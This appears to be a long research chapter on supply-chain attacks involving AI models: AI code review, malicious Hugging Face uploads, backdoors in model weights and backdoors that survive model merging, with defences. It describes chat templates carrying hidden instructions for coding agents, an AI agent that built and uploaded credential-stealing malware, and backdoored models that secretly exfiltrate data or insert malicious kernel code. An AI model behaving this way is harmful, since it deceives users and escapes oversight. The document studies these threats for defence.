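One sentence of instruction therefore made a large difference, and any project could easily add one. But about half the reviewers still missed each flaw, even though nobody had tried to hide it. Adding a second prompted reviewer would raise the chance that someone notices the first flaw from 46 per cent to something below 71 per cent. It would reach 71 per cent only if the two reviewers missed flaws independently, and in practice reviewers often miss a flaw for the same reason, such as not knowing that MD5 is unsafe.

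### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can read every update without getting tired, and they have done well at recognising known malware. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, gave language models only the new code in each update, which cut the text by an average of 95.4 per cent. Their best model flagged all 209 malicious samples and wrongly flagged 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates.

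npm receives about 15 updates a minute, or 21,600 a day. With its false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the model would raise about 86 false alarms a day, which a small team could check. The best earlier method, with a rate of around 5 per cent, would raise more than a thousand.

The perfect detection score is less informative than it looks. Only 46 of the samples were real malicious updates. The other 163 were copies of well-known packages with malware added, and all used the same general kind of attack. The models may also have seen public reports about some of the attacks during training. Wyss and colleagues found that an attacker who adapted the code to the models could still evade them.

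A trial on live packages gives a rough idea of the practical benefit. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) describes a system that monitored PyPI from July to October 2025 for $0.0016 per package. It found 54 malicious packages that the researchers describe as previously unreported. PyPI's administrators confirmed 24 of them. The other 30 had disappeared from the registry before the researchers reported them, so other people had presumably found those too.

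These systems look for malware, which does something recognisably harmful. The Minnesota patches contained subtle bugs, and the closest AI equivalent to their reviewers is Sashiko, a system that reads proposed kernel changes. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, describe how their team at Google built it to help Linux maintainers. According to the documentation for the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, it found 53.6 per cent of the bugs in a test based on 1,000 recent fixes, which is in some sense already above the human level because human reviewers had missed them all. But the test doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people do catch would get past Sashiko.

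Kernel developers disagree about how often Sashiko's reviews raise false alarms. Its documentation gives a rate well within 20 per cent, based on limited manual checks. *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), a maintainer's post in a mailing-list argument, puts the rate at roughly 80 to 90 per cent, while another developer in the thread trusts Sashiko much more than human reviewers. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) reports a similar dispute. Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko mandatory for memory-management patches, said that about 60 per cent of its reviews found real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was a rate per review, and that each review can contain several comments.

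Both sides could be right. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with five comments each, and six of the reviews report one real bug each. Morton's figure would be 60 per cent, but 44 of the 50 comments a maintainer has to read, or 88 per cent, would be false alarms.

The kernel project has nonetheless moved towards AI review. *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the tools in July 2026. By October the project was using AI from Meta for code reviews, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). AI has also added to the human reviewers' work. *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (Tom's Hardware) describes a reviewer who gave up the role because of the volume of poor AI-written patches.

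AI review may be most useful for re-reading old work by a contributor who is already under suspicion, when a delay of a few hours does not matter. Wyss and colleagues' system took an average of 36 seconds per npm update. At that speed, a first pass over 435 commits would take a little over four hours, and people could start with the ones it flagged. They would still have to read the rest, since Sashiko missed nearly half the bugs in its own test. A project that merges models could not re-read old contributions this way, because it has no readable patches.

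## Malicious uploads to model hubs

People who merge models commonly download them from Hugging Face, the largest model hub, where anyone with an account can upload one. By late November 2026 the site had almost 3.3 million public model repositories. Each typically holds a model's weights, settings files and a description page called a model card. Attackers have uploaded malicious repositories. In the attacks documented so far, the harm came from code or other parts of the files, not from anything a model had learned.

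### What users go by

A model's address begins with the name of the account that published it. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, point out that only an organisation's administrators can upload under its name. An address that starts with "openai/" therefore shows that someone with access to OpenAI's account published the model. This does not protect users if they misread the name or if an attacker has stolen the account, as happened to the maintainers of axios and keyv. Publishers can also sign their uploads, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe.

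Many fine-tuned models come from people the user has never heard of, so the user may look at how popular a model is. Hugging Face shows downloads and likes, and has a list of trending models. The download count is easy to misread. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for certain files and does not remove repeat downloads by the same user. A thousand downloads could come from a thousand people or from one automated system that fetches the model every hour for six weeks.

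Leaderboards rank models by their scores on public tests. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin worried that a government or a large organisation could pay for a backdoored model good enough to reach first place. A high rank may not require much money, since merges made without further training have at times reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Models don't have version ranges as packages do, but a program that loads a model by name alone normally gets the newest files in its repository. The publisher can therefore change what users receive without the users doing anything. Users can avoid this by naming an exact revision, much as a lock file does for packages.

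### What the automatic scans examine

The scans mostly address a weakness in an older file format. Many models are stored as pickle files, the default for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can run other code on the user's computer, so loading an untrusted pickle file is much like installing an untrusted package. Hugging Face developed a replacement called Safetensors, which stores the weights but no executable code.

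Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site scans every file each time someone changes a repository. An antivirus program checks for known malware, and a second scan lists the outside functions that a pickle file calls and highlights suspicious ones. If a file has no result beside it, the scan may be pending or may have failed. Hugging Face describes the pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the user responsible for deciding what is safe.

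Several security companies also scan Hugging Face. Protect AI partnered with the site in October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Carreira and Quintero's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* describes continuous checks of more than 2.2 million model and dataset repositories against a large malware database. JFrog's scanner also tries to work out what any code in a model file does, because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, such code is not always malicious. Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's own product does not, and vice versa, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*.

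All of these tools look for harmful code. A model can learn to give a harmful answer without containing any such code, so it can pass every scan.

### Five models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026 a researcher at the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two publishers, with a total of 2,428 downloads by the next day. All five were in GGUF, a format people use to run language models on their own computers.

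The malicious content was in two parts of the files. One was the chat template, a small program that formats a conversation as input for the model. The attackers' templates added instructions that never appeared in the chat window. The other was a block of extra bytes after the weights. The software that loads a model does not read this block. Düzgün's cleaning tool can remove both without changing the weights.

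In the larger campaign, a publisher called Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" chat models, with a program hidden at the end of each file that could give an attacker control of a Windows computer. At first, nothing prompted users to run the program. On 26 November, days after the upload, Mir2k rewrote the templates so that the models would output a request for users to run a command that started it. The attacker behind event-stream had also waited before releasing the payload.

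The other publisher's three models targeted coding agents, which can run commands themselves, and contained no such hidden program. Their templates inserted the malicious instructions only when a certain phrase appeared in the user's message. This is a backdoor with a trigger, but it is in a text file that a person can read.

The title of Düzgün's report mentions more than 2,400 victims, but the evidence doesn't support that many. According to the report, the figure counts downloads and the number of people may be lower. Some of them may never have run the model. Anyone who downloaded Mir2k's files before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that would have led them to start it.

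Five models in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000. That is a minimum for malicious models in general, because the count covers only GGUF files that had these problems and were still online on the day of the scan. The count shows that existing scans had missed some malicious models or had not led anyone to remove them. All five were still available on 27 November.

Düzgün credits Pillar Security with showing in July 2025 that templates could carry hidden instructions. Sixteen months later, attackers were using the method on a public hub.

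### A fake OpenAI model at the top of the trending list

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face, published by an account called Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a program included in the repository. On Windows, that program installed malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

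The imitation topped the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatically generated patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The attacker seems to have faked the popularity that users were relying on, so the download figure is almost useless as an estimate of how many people installed the malware.

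Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found a similar program in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. Their names resembled those of new or popular models, and one included the word "Merged", so someone looking for models to combine could easily have tried it.

The people behind this campaign may also attack packages. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of the campaign's servers also distributed malware that contacted a server known from a malicious npm package. HiddenLayer considers the two campaigns "possibly linked", and this caution is reasonable because criminals sometimes share or rent servers. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a more direct overlap, in which the operator of a malicious npm package used Hugging Face only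 to store malware and stolen data.

### An AI agent that published fake models

On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog reported a smaller campaign in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. A new account had published a credential-stealing program disguised as a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the program. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings.

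The agent's own machine was the first to run the program, 14 seconds after the upload. The program worked as designed, sending the agent's API key, database password and list of tasks to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers could read them.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake model that contained no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning because the repository had no pickle files to scan. The malicious code was in ordinary Python files, which some models need and which run only if the user explicitly allows them to. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day. Nine had been tests, and two were for storing stolen data. Those two were empty, so there is no known victim.

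The agent's carelessness made this case unusually easy to investigate. A more careful operator using the same tools would have left JFrog much less to read. The attempt probably took few resources.

### Which package defences carry over

These uploads attacked users through code and file formats, so the defences for packages apply to them directly. Users who refused to run programs from an unfamiliar repository would have been safe from the fake Privacy Filter and from the agent's second model. A sandbox could have reduced the harm to users who did run them. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have blocked the route the agent's program used to send out stolen data. BitPay adopted a similar limit on network addresses after the event-stream compromise.

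A one-day cooldown would have protected users from the fake Privacy Filter and the agent's models, which both disappeared within a day. It would have worked less well against Mir2k, because the templates changed more than a day after the original upload. To cover such changes, the cooldown would have to restart with each one. Naming an exact revision would have worked better, because users would have stayed on the version with the harmless template.

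A file format can remove some of the places where an attacker could hide malicious content. The Safetensors loader rejects a file with bytes that do not belong to any weight. But models in that format also come with chat templates in a separate file, and someone still has to check those.

Merging would remove some of these payloads by accident. A merging program reads the weights and writes a new file, so it would not copy extra bytes from the source files. A malicious template could survive if whoever did the merge copied it from one of the source models. Any code that ran while the source models were loading would also put that person's computer at risk.

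### A trusted bot with access to everyone's weights

Hugging Face's effort to replace pickle files created a risk of its own. The company ran a service that converted a model to Safetensors and submitted the new file to the model's owner as a pull request from an official account called SFconvertbot. Anyone could request the conversion of any public model.

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model submitted to Hugging Face's conversion service could take control of it. An attacker could then have posed as the service's bot to send pull requests to any repository, or secretly altered each model the service converted. HiddenLayer informed Hugging Face before publishing, and says it stopped short of taking the bot's credentials.

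The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. One Google image model had nearly 3.84 million downloads in the previous month. Its owners had rejected a pull request to change its description page but accepted the bot's new weights, which they could not read. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model, but asked whether someone might have compromised the service earlier.

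The owners could check a conversion with a program that compares the old and new files and lists any weights that differ, since conversion is supposed to leave every weight unchanged. The check resembles rebuilding a package from source and comparing it with the published file. It would not help with a contribution that is meant to change the weights, such as a fine-tuned model, because differences are expected and most are harmless.

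Intruders also reached Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted apps). *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, which breached the systems during security testing.

### Backdoors that researchers have put in weights

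Researchers have repeatedly shown that a model's weights can themselves be made harmful. The best-known early example is PoisonGPT. In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, of the company Mithril Security, edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The AI Incident Database records that the page carried a notice saying it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but the notice did not mention the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done.

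The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. The result is weaker than it sounds, because a test about toxic language is unlikely to reveal a mistake about the moon landing. A question about the landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester who did not know which fact had changed would have to ask about a great many. Mithril had an interest in making the problem look serious, because it was about to launch an open-source tool for proving where models come from and used the article to promote it.

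Later demonstrations have been cheaper or more harmful. The Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment that the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear made public in July 2026. In about an hour, and for less than $100, she used ten training examples to train an open-weight model to write code with a serious security flaw. The model also wrote flawed code in response to new requests and in subjects the examples had not covered. She found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

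Antipov says the model produced the flaw regularly but gives no rate, so the method's reliability is hard to judge. A model that often writes the same flaw is also easier to catch than one that does so only in response to a rare trigger, since anyone who checks the code it writes for security problems may notice the pattern.

Two other demonstrations targeted narrower tasks. Antipov also describes a model made by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin. When it worked on drug development, it emailed data out without telling the user. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports models that behaved normally on every task its researcher tried outside the Linux kernel, but inserted malicious code every time they were asked to change the kernel. Training each one took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor.

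The event-stream payload was just as selective, but it left a file that people could decrypt once they became suspicious.

### Whether anyone has found one in use

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an attacker has distributed a model with a backdoor in its learned weights. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) found "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The malicious uploads reported in November 2026 relied on files rather than backdoors in learned weights.

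News reports can give the opposite impression, because "backdoored model" often refers to a file with malicious code in it. JFrog uses "backdoor" this way when it describes attackers inserting backdoors into models on Hugging Face. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes one such upload that tried to open a connection to a stranger's computer when someone loaded the file. It adds that many of the models flagged at the time may have come from security researchers, so even the count of malicious files probably includes some experiments.

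The lack of reports is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but how much depends on how likely people would be to notice one. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that at least one malicious weight backdoor is in circulation. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent if people would have found and reported the backdoor nine times out of ten, but only to about 18 per cent if they would have done so one time in ten. The figures are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth. Semgrep says there is currently no reliable way to detect these backdoors, particularly when they target one user.

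Attackers may also have had little use for backdoored weights so far. Stolen passwords and cloud keys are valuable immediately, and a malicious file can collect them within seconds of someone running it. A backdoor in the weights has no effect until the right person uses the model for the right task, and the attacker may never learn whether that happened. The attackers most likely to accept this delay and uncertainty are patient and have a particular target, like whoever was behind the XZ Utils backdoor, and their backdoors would be the hardest to find.

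flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* disputes Semgrep's diagnosis, though not its finding that there are no known cases. It argues that the main problem is that people cannot verify a model's integrity, rather than that they cannot reverse engineer it. Its remedies are signed records of a model's origins, training that others can reproduce, and seals that reveal tampering. Huynh and Hardouin had already explained that training is difficult to reproduce because small random differences in hardware and software change the resulting weights, and because repeating the training of a large model often costs too much. A seal is much easier to provide. It would reveal that someone had altered a published model, as Mithril did with GPT-J-6B, but not that the original publisher had put a backdoor in it.

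## Experiments in which one merged model is poisoned

Nobody has publicly reported an attack on a merged model through one of its source models, so the evidence about this risk comes from experiments. Researchers typically fine-tune several models from the same base, put a backdoor in one of them and merge them all. They measure the merged model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and how often the backdoor's trigger still works. The trigger works almost never or almost always, depending on the attack and the merge.

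### Averaging weakens ordinary backdoors

The early results were reassuring enough that Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch*. Someone who distrusts a model would average its weights with those of other models that do the same job. For their main tests, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They made five backdoored versions using five published attacks, then merged them in different combinations. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

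| Attack | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | Merged with the four other backdoored models and one clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

A clean model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen label by mistake, so even a perfect defence would not bring these rates to zero. In the six-model merge, five of the models each had a different backdoor. The merged model's average rate was 23.1 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for the clean model and 95.0 per cent for the backdoored models on their own. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences was slightly higher than the backdoored models' average.

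The merging coefficients explain most of this. A backdoored model's task vector contains both changes that help with its task and changes that produce the backdoor, and the merge multiplies both by the same coefficient. Averaging six models reduces each backdoor's changes to one sixth of their original size. The useful changes shrink too, but they add up across the six models because all six learned the same task.

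A weakened backdoor can stop working altogether, because a classifier outputs only the label with the highest score. Suppose the correct label's score leads the attacker's by 2 points, and the trigger raises the attacker's by 6. If the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, a coefficient of one half leaves an increase of 3 points and the attack succeeds, while one quarter leaves 1.5 points and it fails. Real networks do not scale this neatly, and the correct label's lead varies between inputs.

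When Arora and colleagues averaged a BadNet-backdoored model with one clean model trained on a different set of reviews, the attack still worked 78 to 99.5 per cent of the time, depending on the clean model. When they averaged it with three such clean models, which reduced its share to a quarter, the attack worked 13.1 per cent of the time.

The defence also worked on larger language models. In the same kind of merge, the BadNet rate fell to 7.0 per cent for Llama2-7B and 5.0 per cent for Mistral-7B. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that merging also weakened backdoors in language models that grade other models' answers, even though both models in the merge had been poisoned.

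The result depends on the size of each model's task vector as well as on the coefficient. When Arora and colleagues merged a clean model with a backdoored one that had trained for three times as long, the attack success rate was 67.3 per cent, much higher than for their other pairings. Longer training usually moves the weights further from the base, which probably explains the difference. Merging more models reduced the problem.

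Their defence also requires several models with the same architecture and the same task, and they had no theory of how many would be enough. People often merge models because the models do different things, and then the useful skills weaken as well. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, merged six image classifiers that averaged 83.2 per cent accuracy on their own tasks, and the merged model averaged 63.6 per cent. Someone merging specialists therefore has a reason to keep the coefficients fairly high, and higher coefficients preserve more of any backdoor.

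### BadMerging: one contribution is enough

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack designed to survive a merge, which the five attacks in Arora and colleagues' main tests were not. The paper used CLIP, a family of models that classify pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. Its standard test merged six models, each fine-tuned on a different task. Five came from honest contributors, with tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and pets, and the sixth came from the attacker.

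In these experiments, the attacker had the public base model and data for one task, and could contribute only one model. The attacker did not know the other tasks, the merging method or the coefficients. In the harder version of the test, the attacker wanted to cause errors in somebody else's task, and had only the name of one category in that task and a few example pictures of that category.

Four older attacks succeeded 89 to 100 per cent of the time before merging but no more than 29 per cent of the time afterwards, which is consistent with the dilution argument. The new attack succeeded at least 96.7 per cent of the time under all five merging methods when it targeted the attacker's own task. It succeeded 89 to 99.8 per cent of the time when it targeted the car-recognition task, which the attacker's model had never been trained on.

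The attacker contributed a model for recognising everyday objects and animals. When the models were merged using task arithmetic, the trigger made the combined model label other traffic signs as stop signs 99.1 per cent of the time.

Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. A merge of six clean models averaged 76.5 per cent across the tasks, and the merge with the backdoored model averaged 76.4. Adding more honest contributors weakened the attack only slightly. On the attacker's own task, it succeeded every time in a merge of two models and 92.5 per cent of the time in a merge of eight.

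Dilution can still weaken this attack. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one BadMerging model with nine clean models trained on the same task, giving each a coefficient of 0.1. The attack succeeded 84.0 per cent of the time on one set of images but only 27.3 per cent on another, and the second figure varied a lot between runs. One bad contribution can therefore be enough, but the attack is less likely to succeed when someone merges ten models for the same task than when they merge six models specialised for different tasks.

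Some backdoors survive merging too, even though they were not designed for it. Yang and colleagues backdoored two image models with an existing attack on this type of network, then merged them with four clean ones. Even with the most accurate merging method they tried, the attack success rate stayed above 70 per cent on the backdoored models' tasks. It also rose on tasks from clean models. They suggest that the models use some of the same weights for different tasks, so a backdoor in those weights affects all of those tasks.

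### How close the tests come to real merges

All these experiments use models with a common base, but so do most real merges. Pawlak and colleagues consider the shared base the root of the problem. Every contributor needs its weights to fine-tune it, so an attacker can study them too.

The small number of contributors is also fairly realistic. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes merging two models as the dominant practice. Merging dozens of models might dilute a backdoor much further, but these experiments used at most ten.

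The choice of models is a bigger limitation. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) notes that all earlier demonstrations of backdoors that survive merging used image models. A picture classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a successful attack is easy to define and count. A language model can answer in countless ways, and an attacker might want something more complicated than one wrong label. Li and colleagues tested language models from the Llama and Mistral families, but these were far smaller than the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon.

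The experiments also start with the poisoned model already in the merge. In practice, an attacker would have to persuade someone to choose it. Zhang and colleagues imagine the attacker publishing a model that outperforms its rivals on some task, which takes considerable work. Faking popularity, as the publisher of the imitation Privacy Filter seems to have done, may be easier. The trigger would also have to appear in the inputs of whatever product used the merged model.

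These obstacles may help explain why there are no known victims. They would matter less to an attacker already invited to contribute, such as a company in a joint project. Zhang and colleagues also consider this case, in which several companies train models on private data and share only the weights. The attacker would not have to compete for attention, and its partners could not inspect its training data.

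### Defences during the merge

Unlike someone who downloads a single model, a person who merges models can compare and adjust the contributions before combining them. Researchers have proposed several defenses that use this advantage. All of them assume that the defender does not know the trigger or which contributor, if any, is malicious.

Yang and colleagues' method, Defense-Aware Merging, uses two filters called masks to select which of the contributors' changes to discard. The first mask marks weights where the tasks interfere with one another, and the second marks weights that may belong to a backdoor.

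The method searches for suspicious weights without knowing the trigger. It finds a small change to the input pictures that disrupts the model's answers and uses this change in place of the trigger, assuming that weights which react strongly to it are likely to be involved in a backdoor. It adjusts the two masks in turn, then resets the marked weights to their base-model values. This is a little like accepting a software patch but reverting the lines that look dangerous, although people can't read weights the way they read code.

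Some of the discarded changes were useful, so accuracy falls by about 1 per cent. The attack success rate is 2 to 10 percentage points lower than with existing merging methods. This is a modest gain, since a trigger that worked 70 per cent of the time would still work at least 60 per cent of the time. The method also needs sample pictures from each task, though not their labels.

In the defense proposed by Pawlak and colleagues, the defender trains one clean model and one with a simple, known backdoor. The difference between their weights, the "backdoor vector", is a task vector for the backdoor alone. The defender subtracts it from the merged model. The idea is that different backdoors change the weights in partly similar ways, so removing a known one should weaken an unknown one.

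In Pawlak and colleagues' tests, the subtraction barely reduced accuracy but left much of the attack in place. It also did little against a stronger attack they developed in the same paper. Zhu and colleagues later tested the subtraction method on a merge of six tasks, alongside their own new defence. The table shows their results in per cent, using the version of the subtraction defence that did better against the original attack in Pawlak and colleagues' tests.

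| Defence and test | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, ten models, first set of pictures | 27.3 → 16.6 | 89.7 → 89.6 |
| Subtraction, ten models, second set of pictures | 84.0 → 65.3 | 85.9 → 85.6 |
| Subtraction, stronger attack, first set of pictures | 97.2 → 89.2 | 89.7 → 89.5 |
| Subtraction, stronger attack, second set of pictures | 99.99 → 99.89 | 85.8 → 85.6 |
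| Subtraction, six tasks, tested by Zhu and colleagues | 98.4 → 64.2 | 63.6 → 42.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own defence, six tasks | 98.4 → 0.5 | 63.6 → 58.7 |

The same subtraction that lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points in the first tests lowered it by almost 21 points in the fifth row. This may be partly because subtraction disrupts specialists for six different tasks more easily than ten models that all do the same task. Researchers also have less incentive to find the best settings for a rival's method than for their own, so the subtraction defence may be able to perform better than the fifth row shows.

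Zhu and colleagues' defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization, adds another model to the merge. The defender trains this model to give correct answers even when something in the picture pushes the merged model towards a wrong one. Merging it in dilutes the backdoor and adds changes that counteract the backdoor. The training used 10,000 general pictures, so the defence takes more work than subtraction but needs no data from the contributors.

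They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it. The attack success rate rose only to 2.4 per cent. This is the most encouraging result among the defences, but the same people designed both the defence and the attack, and an outside attacker might think of something they did not. They say the method still needs testing at larger scales and in more varied real-world conditions.

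These three defences were developed for image classifiers, and Pawlak and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their approach works on language models. A project that used subtraction or Zhu and colleagues' method would not learn who had supplied the backdoor, because both correct the merged model as a whole. The same contributor could then submit another backdoored model for the next version.

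### Losing safety behaviour without an attacker

Merging can also make a model less safe even when everyone involved is honest. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this training changes the weights like any other fine-tuning. Averaging weights can therefore dilute the refusals, just as it dilutes a backdoor.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured the effect of merging two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with their own base models in different proportions. As the share of the base model grew, scores on a test of toxic language got worse and settled near the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 per cent for Qwen. Merging weakened the models' restraint but gave them no new hazardous knowledge.

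The same paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because anyone can already download the less safe base model. This argument is reasonable for deliberate misuse, but it is less reassuring for a company that merges a chat model with its base to improve some other quality and offers the result to customers, who would expect it to behave like the original chat model.

A specialist model can cause a similar loss even when no attacker is involved. Its developers may have fine-tuned it for medical or legal knowledge, for example, without checking whether it still refused harmful requests. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods pass on a model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. They proposed including safety examples in the data that some methods use to set their merging coefficients,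 so that the coefficients are chosen to preserve safety as well as other skills.

Merging can also improve safety. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues started with specialist models that were unsafe or had become less safe during training. Combining the specialists' task vectors with task vectors from safety training made the models safer while keeping them useful. This fits with Hammoud and colleagues' finding. In both cases, the merge transfers whatever its source models contain, and the outcome depends on the models and the coefficients.

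People who merge models cannot yet reliably balance safety and capability. Song and Zheng report that cautious merging may leave safety problems in place, while aggressive attempts to remove bias often make a model less fluent and less capable. They call preserving safety while transferring clinical expertise an open challenge for medical models.

### Why testing each contribution is not enough

Li and colleagues found that language models that pass safety tests separately can become unsafe once merged. A project that accepts models from strangers could therefore test each one before merging it, as maintainers do with patches, and still produce an unsafe model.

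The result has two limits. First, both models in each merge had been altered, so an attacker would have had to supply both or persuade someone to combine them. Second, two of the altered chat models gave harmful responses to about a quarter of the test prompts when tested separately, compared with 3 per cent or less for the originals, although the third model's rate hardly changed. A reviewer who compared those two with the originals would have had good reason to reject them, but one who used a lenient pass mark might have accepted them.

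BadMerging shows a different gap in testing models one by one. The model that caused errors with traffic signs appeared to be a model for recognising everyday objects. A reviewer would have tested it on everyday objects, and it would have done well. Nobody would have had a reason to test it on traffic signs until it was merged into a model that was supposed to recognise them.

Testing the flatmap-stream package outside Copay would not have revealed the theft either, but its extra code was visible in the published file.

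A model hub could not solve this by testing combinations in advance. Ten models can be combined in 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group can be merged by several methods with any choice of coefficients. Only the person making a particular merge knows which combination to test, and anyone who later merges the result with another model has to test again.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers check for backdoors both before and after merging. Testing beforehand can identify a bad contributor while the contributions are still separate, and testing afterwards can reveal problems that appear only in the merged model.

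The second test is much better at finding weakened refusals than backdoors. If a merge has weakened a model's refusals, the model will probably give harmful answers to ordinary test questions, so anyone who runs a standard safety test can see the change. With a backdoor, a maintainer who doesn't have the trigger would see only the merged model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which BadMerging barely changed.

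## Searching a model's weights for a hidden behaviour

A maintainer can read a software patch, but someone who receives a fine-tuned model to merge gets a file of numbers and needs another way to inspect it. Models with public weights often pass through many hands, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it easier for a single person to add a backdoor. Model hubs scan files for malicious code, but those scans do not examine what the weights do.

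### What a comparison of weights shows

Comparing two model files shows which weights changed but not what the changes do. If one weight goes from 1.00 to 1.10, the change might help the model answer medical questions, help a backdoor work, or both. Its effect depends on the other weights.

The differences can still hold clues. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to read triggers from them without running the suspect model. Khilar calculated how strongly the changes in the model's early layers acted on each token (a word or piece of a word), then ranked the tokens. The model in most of these experiments had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The simplest version failed because the ranking mostly reflected the base model. Two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78.

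Khilar fine-tuned a handful of clean models from the same base to measure each token's normal score. Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model and another scores 6. In the clean models, the first averages 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second token is the better candidate despite its lower score, because it is six standard deviations above normal and the first is only half a standard deviation above.

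With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in two small models. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows about the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor.

Even a successful search did not show which weights produced the behaviour. When Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined to their base-model values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. A maintainer who reverted those weights, as one might revert suspicious lines in a patch, would have removed the evidence the search relied on without disabling the backdoor.

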